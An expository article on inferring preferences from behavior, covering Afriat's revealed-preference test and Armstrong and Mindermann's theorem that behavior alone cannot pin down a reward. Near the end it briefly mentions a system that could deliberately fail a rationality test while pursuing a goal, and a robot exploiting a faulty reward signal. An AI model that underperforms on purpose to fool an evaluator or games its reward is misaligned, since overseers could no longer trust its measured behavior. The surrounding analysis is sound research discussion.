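# Economic rationalizability and the planner–reward no-free-lunch theorem: what can be learned about preferences from behavior

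## The problem of reading preferences from behavior

Economists and computer scientists both have methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Economists call this revealed preference, and computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning. Wants can't be observed directly, so both fields have to assume something about how wants lead to actions. Two theorems show how much the inferences depend on that assumption. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly which purchases are consistent with a consumer who always buys the best bundle she can afford. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proved that without any assumption about how wants lead to actions, any behavior is consistent with any wants.

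### One purchase, several explanations

Suppose Ana decides on the first of the month to save $200 of her next pay. When the pay arrives on the fifteenth, she spends the $200 on a weekend away. An observer sees only the plan and the purchase.

Perhaps Ana's tastes changed. Suppose that, on some scale of how much she wants things, saving is worth 10 to her, and that on the first of the month she expected a weekend away to be worth 8. Then an old friend came to town and the weekend became worth 12. In that case, both her plan to save and her decision to change it were sensible.

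Ana may instead have acted on a false belief. In this case, the weekend is worth 8 to her all along, but on the fourteenth a colleague wrongly tells her that a bonus is coming. She thinks the bonus will take care of her savings, so saving the $200 as well would add only 6, and she mistakenly spends it.

A lapse of self-control would produce the same behavior. Suppose saving is worth 10 to Ana and the weekend is worth 8, and her beliefs are correct, but she discounts anything that is not immediate by 30 percent. On the first, both options are in the future and count as 7 and 5.6, so she plans to save. On the fifteenth, the weekend is immediate and counts as the full 8, while saving still counts as 7, so she chooses the weekend. Economists call this present focus.

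The observer's record is the same in all three cases, but a banking app acting on Ana's behalf should leave her alone in one, correct the rumor in another, and lock the money away before payday in the third.

This problem arises in real experiments. In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them revise their choice a week later, only about 20 percent chose a healthy one. Many readers took this as a textbook failure of self-control. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, reproduce the figures with imaginary people who have no self-control problem. On the day, each person has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 points; otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know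 how she will feel should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one's expected advantage, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, is negative. If 38 percent of people are in that position and the other 62 percent know in advance, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent, order healthy food ahead of time, 20 percent want it on the day, and everyone who switches does so in the unhealthy direction. False beliefs, such as overoptimism about one's future schedule, can produce similar revisions, and Strack and Taubinsky's results imply that this kind of experiment cannot identify those either.

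The problem can arise even without a plan. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that doesn't work. He may think it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may like the side effects.

### Rewards, planners and policies

Some vocabulary makes the ambiguity precise. A *reward* is a function that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. Economists say "utility" and machine-learning researchers say "reward" for the same thing. A *policy* is the full rule for what a person does in each situation, including situations that never come up. (Economists usually keep that word for taxes and regulations.) A *planner* is the rule that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes every bias and error the person has on the way. Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as

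p(R) = π

where p is the planner, R the reward and π the policy. A planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy are a *compatible pair*.

Ana's second and third stories share a reward, with saving at 10 and the weekend at 8, but differ in the planner. The first story has a planner that makes no mistakes and a different reward, which depends on whether the friend is in town. One month shows only a small part of a policy, so more watching might separate the stories. If Ana spends her savings every month and no friend ever visits, the first story becomes doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore make the assumption most favorable to the observer. They assume that he already knows the entire policy π and can predict every action, so further watching would teach him nothing, but he still has to split π into the planner p and the reward R.

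Both fields describe "each situation" with a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choices that unfold over time. The model has a set of *states*, which for Ana might record her bank balance, the date and whether her friend is visiting. In each state she can take certain *actions*, such as saving or spending. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone driving a car, the states are the car's positions and orientations, the actions are signals to the wheel and the brake, and the physics of the car determines the transitions.

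The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9 per month, a reward of 10 two months away counts as 8.1. Steady discounting never makes anyone abandon a plan by itself, because the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach. Ana's 30 percent markdown, by contrast, applies to everything except the present, so her choice changes when the weekend arrives.

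A perfectly rational planner takes the reward and returns the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a are the state and action at each step. The observer gets the process with R missing and has to fill it in. He also has to decide whose transition probabilities to use, the true ones or the ones the person believes in, and in the story of the bonus these come apart. Economists often assume that they coincide, under the name of rational expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both literatures, call that a strong assumption.

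### Testing, identification and welfare

The question of whether behavior "reveals" preferences has at least three meanings, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

To test a model of behavior, the analyst fixes a planner, say "always takes the best affordable option", and checks whether any reward would produce the observed choices. How informative a pass is depends on the model's *testable content*, meaning the possible observations that it rules out, and there may be none. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles fits every set of purchases, since whatever she buys is as good as anything else. Assuming that she prefers more to less gives the model some content, because she can then no longer buy basket A on a day when B is cheaper and B on a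 day when A is cheaper.

A model that looks demanding can still rule out little behavior. Take the hypothesis that Ana is time-consistent, so that any change of plan reflects news about her circumstances. If she is choosing between saving and spending, some time-consistent reward fits her plan to save unless she would prefer to spend on payday in every circumstance that might arise. Strack and Taubinsky note in the 2026 published version of their paper that researchers rarely see such complete reversals. Passing this test would therefore be weak evidence that Ana has no trouble with self-control.

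A reward is identified if it is the only one that would fit unlimited data of a given kind under stated assumptions. All the rewards that fit the data under those assumptions make up the *identified set*. A large set is sometimes harmless. For example, doubling every score or adding 5 to all of them changes neither a rational planner's choices nor the ranking of outcomes. But the set is a problem when it contains rewards that imply different things about what the person would want.

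Rawat and Rust treat the question as one of inverting the function that takes a discount factor, a reward and a set of beliefs and produces a policy. In general it can't be inverted, because a policy supplies too few numbers to determine the inputs. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward consists of 30 numbers. A policy that gives the probability of each action in each state supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in a state must sum to one. So even an analyst who knows the discount factor and the beliefs is 10 numbers short of determining the reward.

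The planner can be just as hard to identify. Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who divide a chore between two dates. Asked in advance, they split it evenly, but when the first date comes they do 45 percent of it on average. The analyst wants to know how much weight these people put on later costs relative to immediate ones, where 1 means no present focus and anything lower means some. Even if the analyst knows that the cost of effort rises with its cube, the estimate may be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes about how busy people will be on the two dates and when they find out. The lowest figure describes someone who focuses heavily on the present, and the highest describes someone who cares far more about later costs than immediate ones. All of these estimates match the data exactly. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing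 of Choices*, reach a similar conclusion about procrastination. If people become more likely to finish a task as its deadline nears, any degree of present focus can account for the timing, given a suitable distribution of payoffs.

To assess welfare, we need to know whether the reward function that fits a person's behavior also reflects what is good for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. A model that assigns a high reward to smoking will predict this person's behavior very well but may still miss what he values.

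American workplace retirement accounts provide a sharper case. *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers employees whose employer matched their contributions and who could withdraw money without penalty. Contributing less than the employer would match meant turning down free money. Half of them did so, at an average cost of 1.3 percent of annual pay. A reward that includes an enormous dislike of paperwork, for example, could fit this behavior, but few people would accept it as an account of the employees' interests. When the researchers told some of these employees specifically what they were giving up, contributions did not rise, so ignorance of the match is probably not the main explanation.

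### Two literatures

The economic literature begins with Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's biography, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. That inference works only to the extent that people choose what is good for them. Afriat's theorem later gave economists a complete test of whether a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximizing a utility function. Another branch, dynamic discrete choice, studies sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car. Its practitioners assume that people maximize utility, and they attribute the apparent randomness of choices to shocks to taste that the person feels but the analyst can't see. They usually aim to predict what people would do under untried rules.

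Inverse reinforcement learning is a more recent way to infer preferences from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the inverse problem of extracting the reward from observed, optimal behavior. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimizing. They also recognized that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal, an identification problem they called "degeneracy". As a heuristic, they chose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

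People do not always choose the best action, and later researchers mostly assumed that people's mistakes were random. Evans and colleagues added false beliefs and temptation to the planner. In one example, a simulated diner eats at a donut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian cafe on one. Their model gives a 59 percent probability that the diner prefers the cafe and gave in to temptation on the way there. Without temptation in the planner, the same method yields a preference for donuts.

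### Why developers want the reward

A developer who wants a machine to behave as people do can use imitation learning, which copies their policy without inferring their preferences. This is enough for many tasks, but a machine that copies Ana will also spend the $200. To do better than she did, a machine needs information about what she was trying to achieve when she failed.

The other main reason is that the world changes. Steinhardt and Evans compare people driving in the 1930s with a self-driving car. Those drivers' physical actions transfer poorly to the car, though the drivers presumably also wanted to arrive quickly and safely. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved overall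 route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Economists want utilities for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that economists couldn't predict the effect of a cut from past behavior alone. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

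All of this depends on having the right reward, and a reward that predicts behavior well can still be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. That might satisfy a developer who only wanted forecasts, but a developer who used the inferred reward to choose her next project would give her more boring work.

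## Testing choices against a fixed model of rationality

Before asking whether a reward is the right one, an analyst needs to know whether any reward fits the choices. Afriat's theorem gives a test for this when the choices are a finite list of purchases. It fixes the planner as the rule "always buy a bundle at least as good as anything else you can afford". The purchases pass the test exactly when some increasing utility function would have produced them under this rule. Economists call such a function a *rationalization* of the purchases.

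### From receipts to a utility function

Suppose Ana buys only rice and beans. On day 1, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and she buys 5 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. On day 2, the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of each. With rice listed first, prices (1, 2) go with the bundle (5, 1), and prices (2, 1) go with the bundle (2, 2). The analyst works out what each bundle would have cost on each day.

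| | Bundle (5, 1), bought on day 1 | Bundle (2, 2), bought on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At day 1 prices | $7 | $6 |
| At day 2 prices | $11 | $6 |

On day 1 Ana bought (5, 1) for $7 when (2, 2) would have cost her $6. (5, 1) is therefore *revealed preferred* to (2, 2), and strictly so, because she could have bought (2, 2) and kept a dollar. If the two had cost the same, the preference would only be weak, since she might have been indifferent. On day 2 she spent $6 and (5, 1) would have cost $11, so her not buying it is no evidence about her tastes.

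With a longer list, the analyst draws an arrow from each day's bundle to every other bundle that would have cost no more that day, then looks for loops. A loop of weak arrows is acceptable, because Ana could be indifferent between all the bundles in it. A loop with at least one strict arrow would mean that she prefers some bundle to itself. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out loops of this second kind. Ana's two days produce one arrow and no loop, so she passes. With two goods, comparing bundles in pairs is enough to find any violation, but with three or more, a violation may appear only in a longer loop.

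The analyst can now build a utility function. For each day t she looks for a number uₜ, the utility of that day's bundle, and a positive multiplier λₜ, roughly what one more dollar was worth to the shopper that day. The numbers have to satisfy the *Afriat inequalities*, one for every pair of days s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·bₛ − pₜ·bₜ)

Here pₜ·bₛ is the cost, at day t's prices, of the bundle bought on day s. If that bundle would have cost $3 more than the one Ana chose on day t, it can be better by at most three times the value of a dollar. If it would have cost $3 less, it must be worse by at least that much.

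For Ana the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 5λ₂, which together amount to

λ₁ ≤ u₁ − u₂ ≤ 5λ₂

Taking u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and both multipliers equal to 1 satisfies this. The utility of any bundle x, with x₁ kilos of rice and x₂ of beans, is then the smaller of two expressions, one for each day:

U(x) = min{1 + (x₁ + 2x₂ − 7), 2x₁ + x₂ − 6}

This works for both days. Anything Ana could afford on day 1 costs at most $7, so the first expression, and therefore U, is at most 1, and (5, 1) scores exactly 1. Anything she could afford on day 2 costs at most $6, so the second expression, and therefore U, is at most 0, and (2, 2) scores exactly 0.

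Other numbers work too. With u₁ = 3, λ₁ = 2 and the rest unchanged, the function becomes

V(x) = min{3 + 2(x₁ + 2x₂ − 7), 2x₁ + x₂ − 6}

V also makes both purchases optimal, but it ranks some bundles that Ana has not bought in a different order than U does. U gives 3 kilos of each good a score of 3 and gives 6 kilos of rice with 1 of beans a score of 2, while V gives them 3 and 5. A friend stocking Ana's kitchen would bring different groceries depending on which function he used, and he could not use her receipts to choose between them. The test therefore produces a set of utility functions, some of which, like U and V, differ in more than scale.

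### The four conditions and the hard step

Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem as the equivalence of four conditions on a finite list of purchases:

1. Some *locally nonsatiated* preference ranking rationalizes the purchases. Local nonsatiation means that, however close one looks to any bundle, there is another that the person likes better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. The Afriat inequalities have a solution in which every multiplier is positive.
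4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less.)

Most of the proof is short. A strictly increasing utility function gives a locally nonsatiated ranking, and nobody with such a ranking can produce a loop with a strict arrow. If the Afriat inequalities have a solution, the "smallest expression" formula gives the utility function, for the reason just checked with Ana. The hard step is getting from GARP to the inequalities, because the inequalities require numbers that fit every pair of days at once and GARP concerns only the directions of the arrows.

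Dziewulski and colleagues find the numbers by working down from the top of the revealed ranking. Bundles with nothing strictly above them get utility 0 and multiplier 1. At each lower level, they set the utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities from all the levels above, then set the multiplier high enough that the better bundles, which were too expensive on the day the shopper bought the lower one, can keep their higher utilities. They use GARP only once, to guarantee that when two bundles are at the same level, neither was strictly cheaper on the day the shopper bought the other. In Ana's case, this method gives day 1 a utility of 0 and day 2 a utility of −1, with both multipliers at 1. Adding 1 to both utilities gives U.

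If any locally nonsatiated ranking fits the purchases, then so does a continuous, concave and increasing utility function, a result that surprised economists. An economist who already assumes nonsatiation can therefore assume diminishing returns too, with no added risk that a finite list of purchases will refute her. The added assumption still affects what she infers about bundles that nobody bought.

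The test also takes little computation. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives two methods. The first uses a standard algorithm for tracing paths through a network to check N purchases for loops, in a number of steps proportional to N³. The second solves directly for the utilities and multipliers, using a linear program with about N² constraints and 2N unknowns.

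### Why more has to be better

A constant utility function fits any set of purchases, so the test can reject some only if it assumes local nonsatiation, the technical version of "more is better".

Suppose Ana buys a $7 bundle when another cost $5. If she maximizes, the $7 bundle is at least as good as the $5 one. Local nonsatiation implies that some bundle very close to the $5 one is better than it and still costs less than $7. The $7 bundle must be at least as good as this nearby bundle, so it is strictly better than the $5 one. Without local nonsatiation, every arrow would be weak and no loop could violate GARP. In the Afriat inequalities, a constant utility function would have equal utilities and zero multipliers, so requiring positive multipliers excludes it.

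The word "local" matters too, because the argument works only if goods can be bought in small amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two goods sold only in whole units. A shopper buys one unit of the first good when the prices are (3, 2), and one unit of the second when they are (2, 3). Each time she buys the more expensive good, which violates GARP. But if she wants as many units as possible, both purchases are optimal, because the dollar she would have saved by buying the cheaper good could not have bought another unit. The violation would be informative if she had another use for the dollar.

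### Measuring how badly the test fails

Now suppose Ana buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 2) one day and (3, 1) at prices (2, 1) another day. She spends $7 each day, and each day the other bundle would have cost $5. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other. The Afriat inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when the multipliers are positive, so no increasing utility function fits her choices.

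Real data often fail the test, sometimes by a few cents, so economists measure how serious the failure is. The most common measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). The analyst picks a number e between 0 and 1 and draws an arrow from one bundle to another only if the second cost at most e times what the shopper spent on the first. Lowering e removes arrows, and the index is the highest e at which no loop with a strict arrow remains, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one. In Ana's case both arrows are strict as long as 5 < 7e. At e = 5/7 they become weak, so her index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

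Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what such a number means. Under every continuous, increasing utility function we might attribute to Ana, she could have done as well for about two-sevenths less money on at least one day. Under at least one such function, she could not have saved materially more than that on either day.

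Many papers simplify this by saying that a person with an index of 0.8 "wastes" 20 percent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal she could have reached for less money, when by assumption no utility function fits her choices. In one of his examples, a shopper with an index of 0.8 spends 1 on each of two days, but she could have bought the same two bundles on the opposite days for 1.3 in total, a saving of 35 percent. The index depends on how far budgets must shrink to break the loop at its weakest arrow, so it can miss savings elsewhere in the loop.

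Comparing people by their scores is also risky. Echenique imagines two shoppers who switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice seems much more consistent, but both score 0.8. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and their definition answers the complaint about waste, but it does not make the index a good measure of how stable someone's tastes are.

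### What people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, each time dividing points between two accounts along a budget line. The computer drew each line at random, and the line set how many points a person gained in one account for each point given up in the other. At the end, the computer picked one decision and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

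The average index in the Dutch sample was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though their 50 decisions gave them more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with higher incomes and more education scored higher, and older people scored lower. A score one standard deviation higher for the person who handled a household's finances was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

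A later experiment makes that harder to believe. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 decisions of the same kind. The average index was 0.941, and 28.2 percent of the customers had no violations. The researchers also ran the test on two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, where the average was similar, at 0.946. But people's scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket, and measures that allow for misperceived prices gave much the same result. Some of this may be measurement error, since the researchers had to construct monthly prices and budgets from receipts. It is still possible that the Dutch score predicts wealth because it captures skill with unfamiliar financial problems, which may have little to do with grocery shopping.

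### What a pass establishes

Someone who passes has made choices that a utility maximizer could have made. Passing means more if she could easily have failed. If Ana has $7 to spend at each of the two sets of prices above, she contradicts herself only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper good both times. A shopper who divided her money at random would do that one time in nine, so she would pass about 89 percent of the time.

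Crawford and Tian (2026) show in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that adding goods makes GARP even harder to violate. In their example with two budgets, about 82 percent of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95 percent with three. For a fixed number of purchases, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, if relative prices keep varying. A violation requires at least one bundle that is heavily weighted toward particular goods, but when there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money thinly across them.

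More purchases make the test harder to pass. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choices on their 22 budgets, only 1.5 percent of the scores were above 0.9. So their customers were not choosing at random, and a high score in the experiment is evidence of some regularity.

Passing the test isn't evidence that someone's choices come from maximizing anything. A shopper who always spends half her money on each of two goods, without thinking about what she would enjoy, passes at every set of prices, because her purchases are exactly those of someone who maximizes the product of the two quantities, x₁ × x₂. Real subjects use rules like this. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 302 customers one task about risk and one about sharing money with a stranger. In each task, 26 percent picked options near the middle when the two prices were similar. Of those who did so in the risk task,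 45 percent also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The researchers think a rule of thumb used in both tasks is a likelier explanation than a link between people's attitudes to risk and to strangers.

A person's choices may be consistent but still odd. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people almost always put all their points in the same account. Someone who always did so would have an index of 1, because a utility function that counts only that account fits perfectly. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so these people were often putting everything into the more expensive one for no benefit. To detect such behavior, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money and its probability. With the mirrored choices included,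 the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

A failed test is also ambiguous. It shows that no single increasing utility function fits the choices under the assumed planner and budgets. Ana may have made mistakes, or her tastes may have changed between the two days. Chen and colleagues found signs of changing tastes among the supermarket's customers, who shifted from meat toward vegetables in spring.

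### Radars and language models

Engineers have used Afriat's test as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2020), Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues consider a drone tracked by an enemy radar. A "cognitive" radar adjusts its signals to get the most useful information from limited resources. The drone's operators want to know whether the radar does this and, if so, what it optimizes, so they can predict its next move.

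The drone's maneuvers replace prices, and the radar's responses replace bundles. In one version, the drone varies how unpredictably it moves, and the radar responds by changing its waveform, which affects the noise in its measurements. After several rounds, the operators check whether the Afriat inequalities have a solution. If they do, the same formula that produced U for Ana gives a set of utility functions for the radar.

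In his later monograph, Krishnamurthy compares Afriat's method with classical inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the observed policy is optimal. Afriat's method first checks whether the behavior is consistent with optimization. It also lets the observer choose the "prices", whereas in classical methods the observer only watches. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to select one reward, but Krishnamurthy keeps the whole set that fits the behavior and uses it to bound predictions. He considers a single estimate of little use because any increasing transformation of it would fit equally well.

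The engineers need assumptions that economists can often do without. A shopper's receipt shows what she spent, but a radar's budget isn't recorded, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues derive it from a model of how the radar tracks targets. If that model is wrong, the arrows are wrong too. The operators also observe the radar's responses with noise, which can create false violations or hide real ones. The researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no check with a statistical test, and they choose maneuvers that keep one type of error within a set limit while making the other as rare as possible. They also assume that the radar does not take the test into account. A radar that did could deliberately respond badly and fail the test even though it was pursuing a goal.

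*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes giving the test to language models. A developer would ask a model to divide budgets at many different prices and, during training, penalize it by the amount its index falls short of 1. This requires no human judgments about which answers are good. The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a loop depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. Andrews therefore recommends drawing the prices at random, which makes such ties extremely unlikely. In a 2023 experiment he cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, higher than people in comparable experiments, but the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have a terrible objective, so developers would need other methods to decide what that objective should be.

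## Leaving the model of rationality open

Afriat's test can reject a shopper's choices because the analyst has fixed the planner in advance. But people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, so an observer might prefer to infer the planner along with the reward. In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the most favorable conditions for doing this. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought researchers had made very little headway on it. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that nobody can solve it from behavior alone.

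### Any reward fits any policy

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer knows the environment and Ana's complete policy π. A reward gives each combination of state and action a score between −1 and 1. Any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner, even one that ignores the reward.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. The second half of the theorem, that any planner able to return π does so for some reward, is true by definition. Ana's behavior therefore rules out the planners that never return π, but it doesn't rule out any rewards.

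Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves some ambiguities about her reward. The ambiguity from leaving the model of rationality open can remain however many environments the observer sees, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever Ana does in each one.

Better predictions would not help either, because every compatible pair already predicts Ana's behavior perfectly. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish between two pairs, even when they differ completely on which of her actions are mistakes.

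### Counting the planners

A small example shows how little the observer learns. Suppose Ana's friend is either in town or away, and in each state Ana can save or spend. A reward assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rewards. A policy assigns an action to each state, so there are four. A planner maps each of the 16 rewards to one of the four policies, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion.

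The observer sees that Ana spends when her friend is in town and saves otherwise. One possible reward gives 1 to saving and 0 to spending in both states. There are 4¹⁵ planners that turn this reward into Ana's policy, because a planner's output for this reward must be her policy, but its output for each of the other 15 rewards can be any of the four policies. The count is the same for each of the other 15 rewards, including the one that gives 1 to spending and 0 to saving.

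Now suppose the observer considers all planners equally likely, whatever the reward. The probability of Ana's policy given any particular reward is 4¹⁵/4¹⁶, or 1/4. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | π) = P(π | R) × P(R) / P(π) = (1/4 × P(R)) / (1/4) = P(R)

If he was 70 percent confident in some reward before he saw what Ana does, he is still 70 percent confident in it afterward.

Removing the planners that ignore the reward does not change this. There are only four of them, one for each policy, and without them each reward is compatible with 4¹⁵ − 1 of the remaining 4¹⁶ − 4 planners, which is again exactly a quarter. No restriction on planners will help if it treats all rewards alike. The observer can learn about Ana's reward only if he already has a view about how scores relate to actions.

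Suppose he gives 90 percent of his confidence to the planner that picks the action with the higher score and saves when there is a tie, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over all planners. Only three of the 16 rewards lead to Ana's policy under his favorite planner. If he starts out thinking all 16 are equally likely, observing her policy raises his probability that one of those three is correct from 19 percent to about 90 percent. But if he had favored the planner that picks the lower score, the same observations would have made him just as confident in those three rewards with every 0 and 1 swapped.

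### Degenerate and reversed pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that exist for every policy. All three are degenerate: they fit Ana's behavior perfectly without explaining it.

| Planner | Reward | What a banking app should do for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone, since she is always right |
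| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Overrule her every time, since she is always wrong |

Reversing any compatible pair (p, R) also gives a compatible pair. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every score and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the *reversed pair* (−p, −R) produces the same policy.

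In the story about self-control, saving was worth 10 to Ana and the weekend 8. In the reversed version, saving is worth −10 and the weekend −8. The weekend is the better option, so planning to save was a mistake and going away was the right choice. An app that acted on this version would help her spend her savings.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An app that doesn't know Ana's reward might look for a cautious policy that is tolerable under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly this can fail. They measure the app's *regret*, which is the expected reward under the best possible policy minus the expected reward under the app's policy.

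Suppose the app's policy earns v under some reward R, while the best policy would earn M and the worst would earn m. The app's regret is M − v. Under the reward −R, the app earns −v and the best policy would earn −m, so the app's regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the app does, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. The worst policy's regret under R is M − m. If we choose R to make this gap as wide as possible, then every policy has, under either R or −R, at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have.

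For example, suppose either that saving is worth 1 and spending −1, or the other way around. An app that always saves has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum and the lowest it can guarantee.

The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive a faulty reward signal. In one example, a household robot receives the maximum signal whenever it stands in the shower. The signal could be wrong about the shower, or right about the shower and wrong about baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty signal with Ana's flawed policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the bound to smaller sets of candidate rewards, using the fact that no policy can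 do well on both a typical reward and its inverse.

This bound describes the worst case for someone who can't dismiss any reward. It no longer applies to the app's developers if they have some reason to reject the mirror image of Ana's true reward. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising because they had assumed no connection between the signal and the true reward. They then study what happens when the signal is reliable in some states.

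The first theorem is open to the same criticism. Armstrong and Mindermann describe its proof as trivial. A reviewer of an early draft they submitted to NeurIPS 2018 saw little in this part of the paper that Everitt and colleagues had not already shown, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their other result, about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not single out the right pair

Many problems seem unsolvable if every hypothesis counts equally. After 2, 4, 6, 8, any number could come next, but most people would say 10, because the rule that gives 10 is simpler than the alternatives. Perhaps the observer should also favor simple planner–reward pairs. Most of the 4.3 billion planners in the counting example are tables that match rewards to policies without any pattern, and in a realistic environment such tables would be enormously long. Favoring simplicity would rule out nearly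 all of them.

To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million 9s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain them. This form of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its shortest program.

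The shortest program for the simplest pair compatible with Ana's policy produces π if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. With one more instruction, it defines a planner that returns π for every reward and pairs it with a reward of zero. This is the indifferent pair, so its program is at most a few instructions longer than the one for the simplest pair. The greedy pair needs slightly more, because its program has to check whether each action is the one π would choose, score it 1 or 0, and pick the action with the highest score. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7, that the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Proposition 8 is that every compatible pair is about as simple as its reverse.

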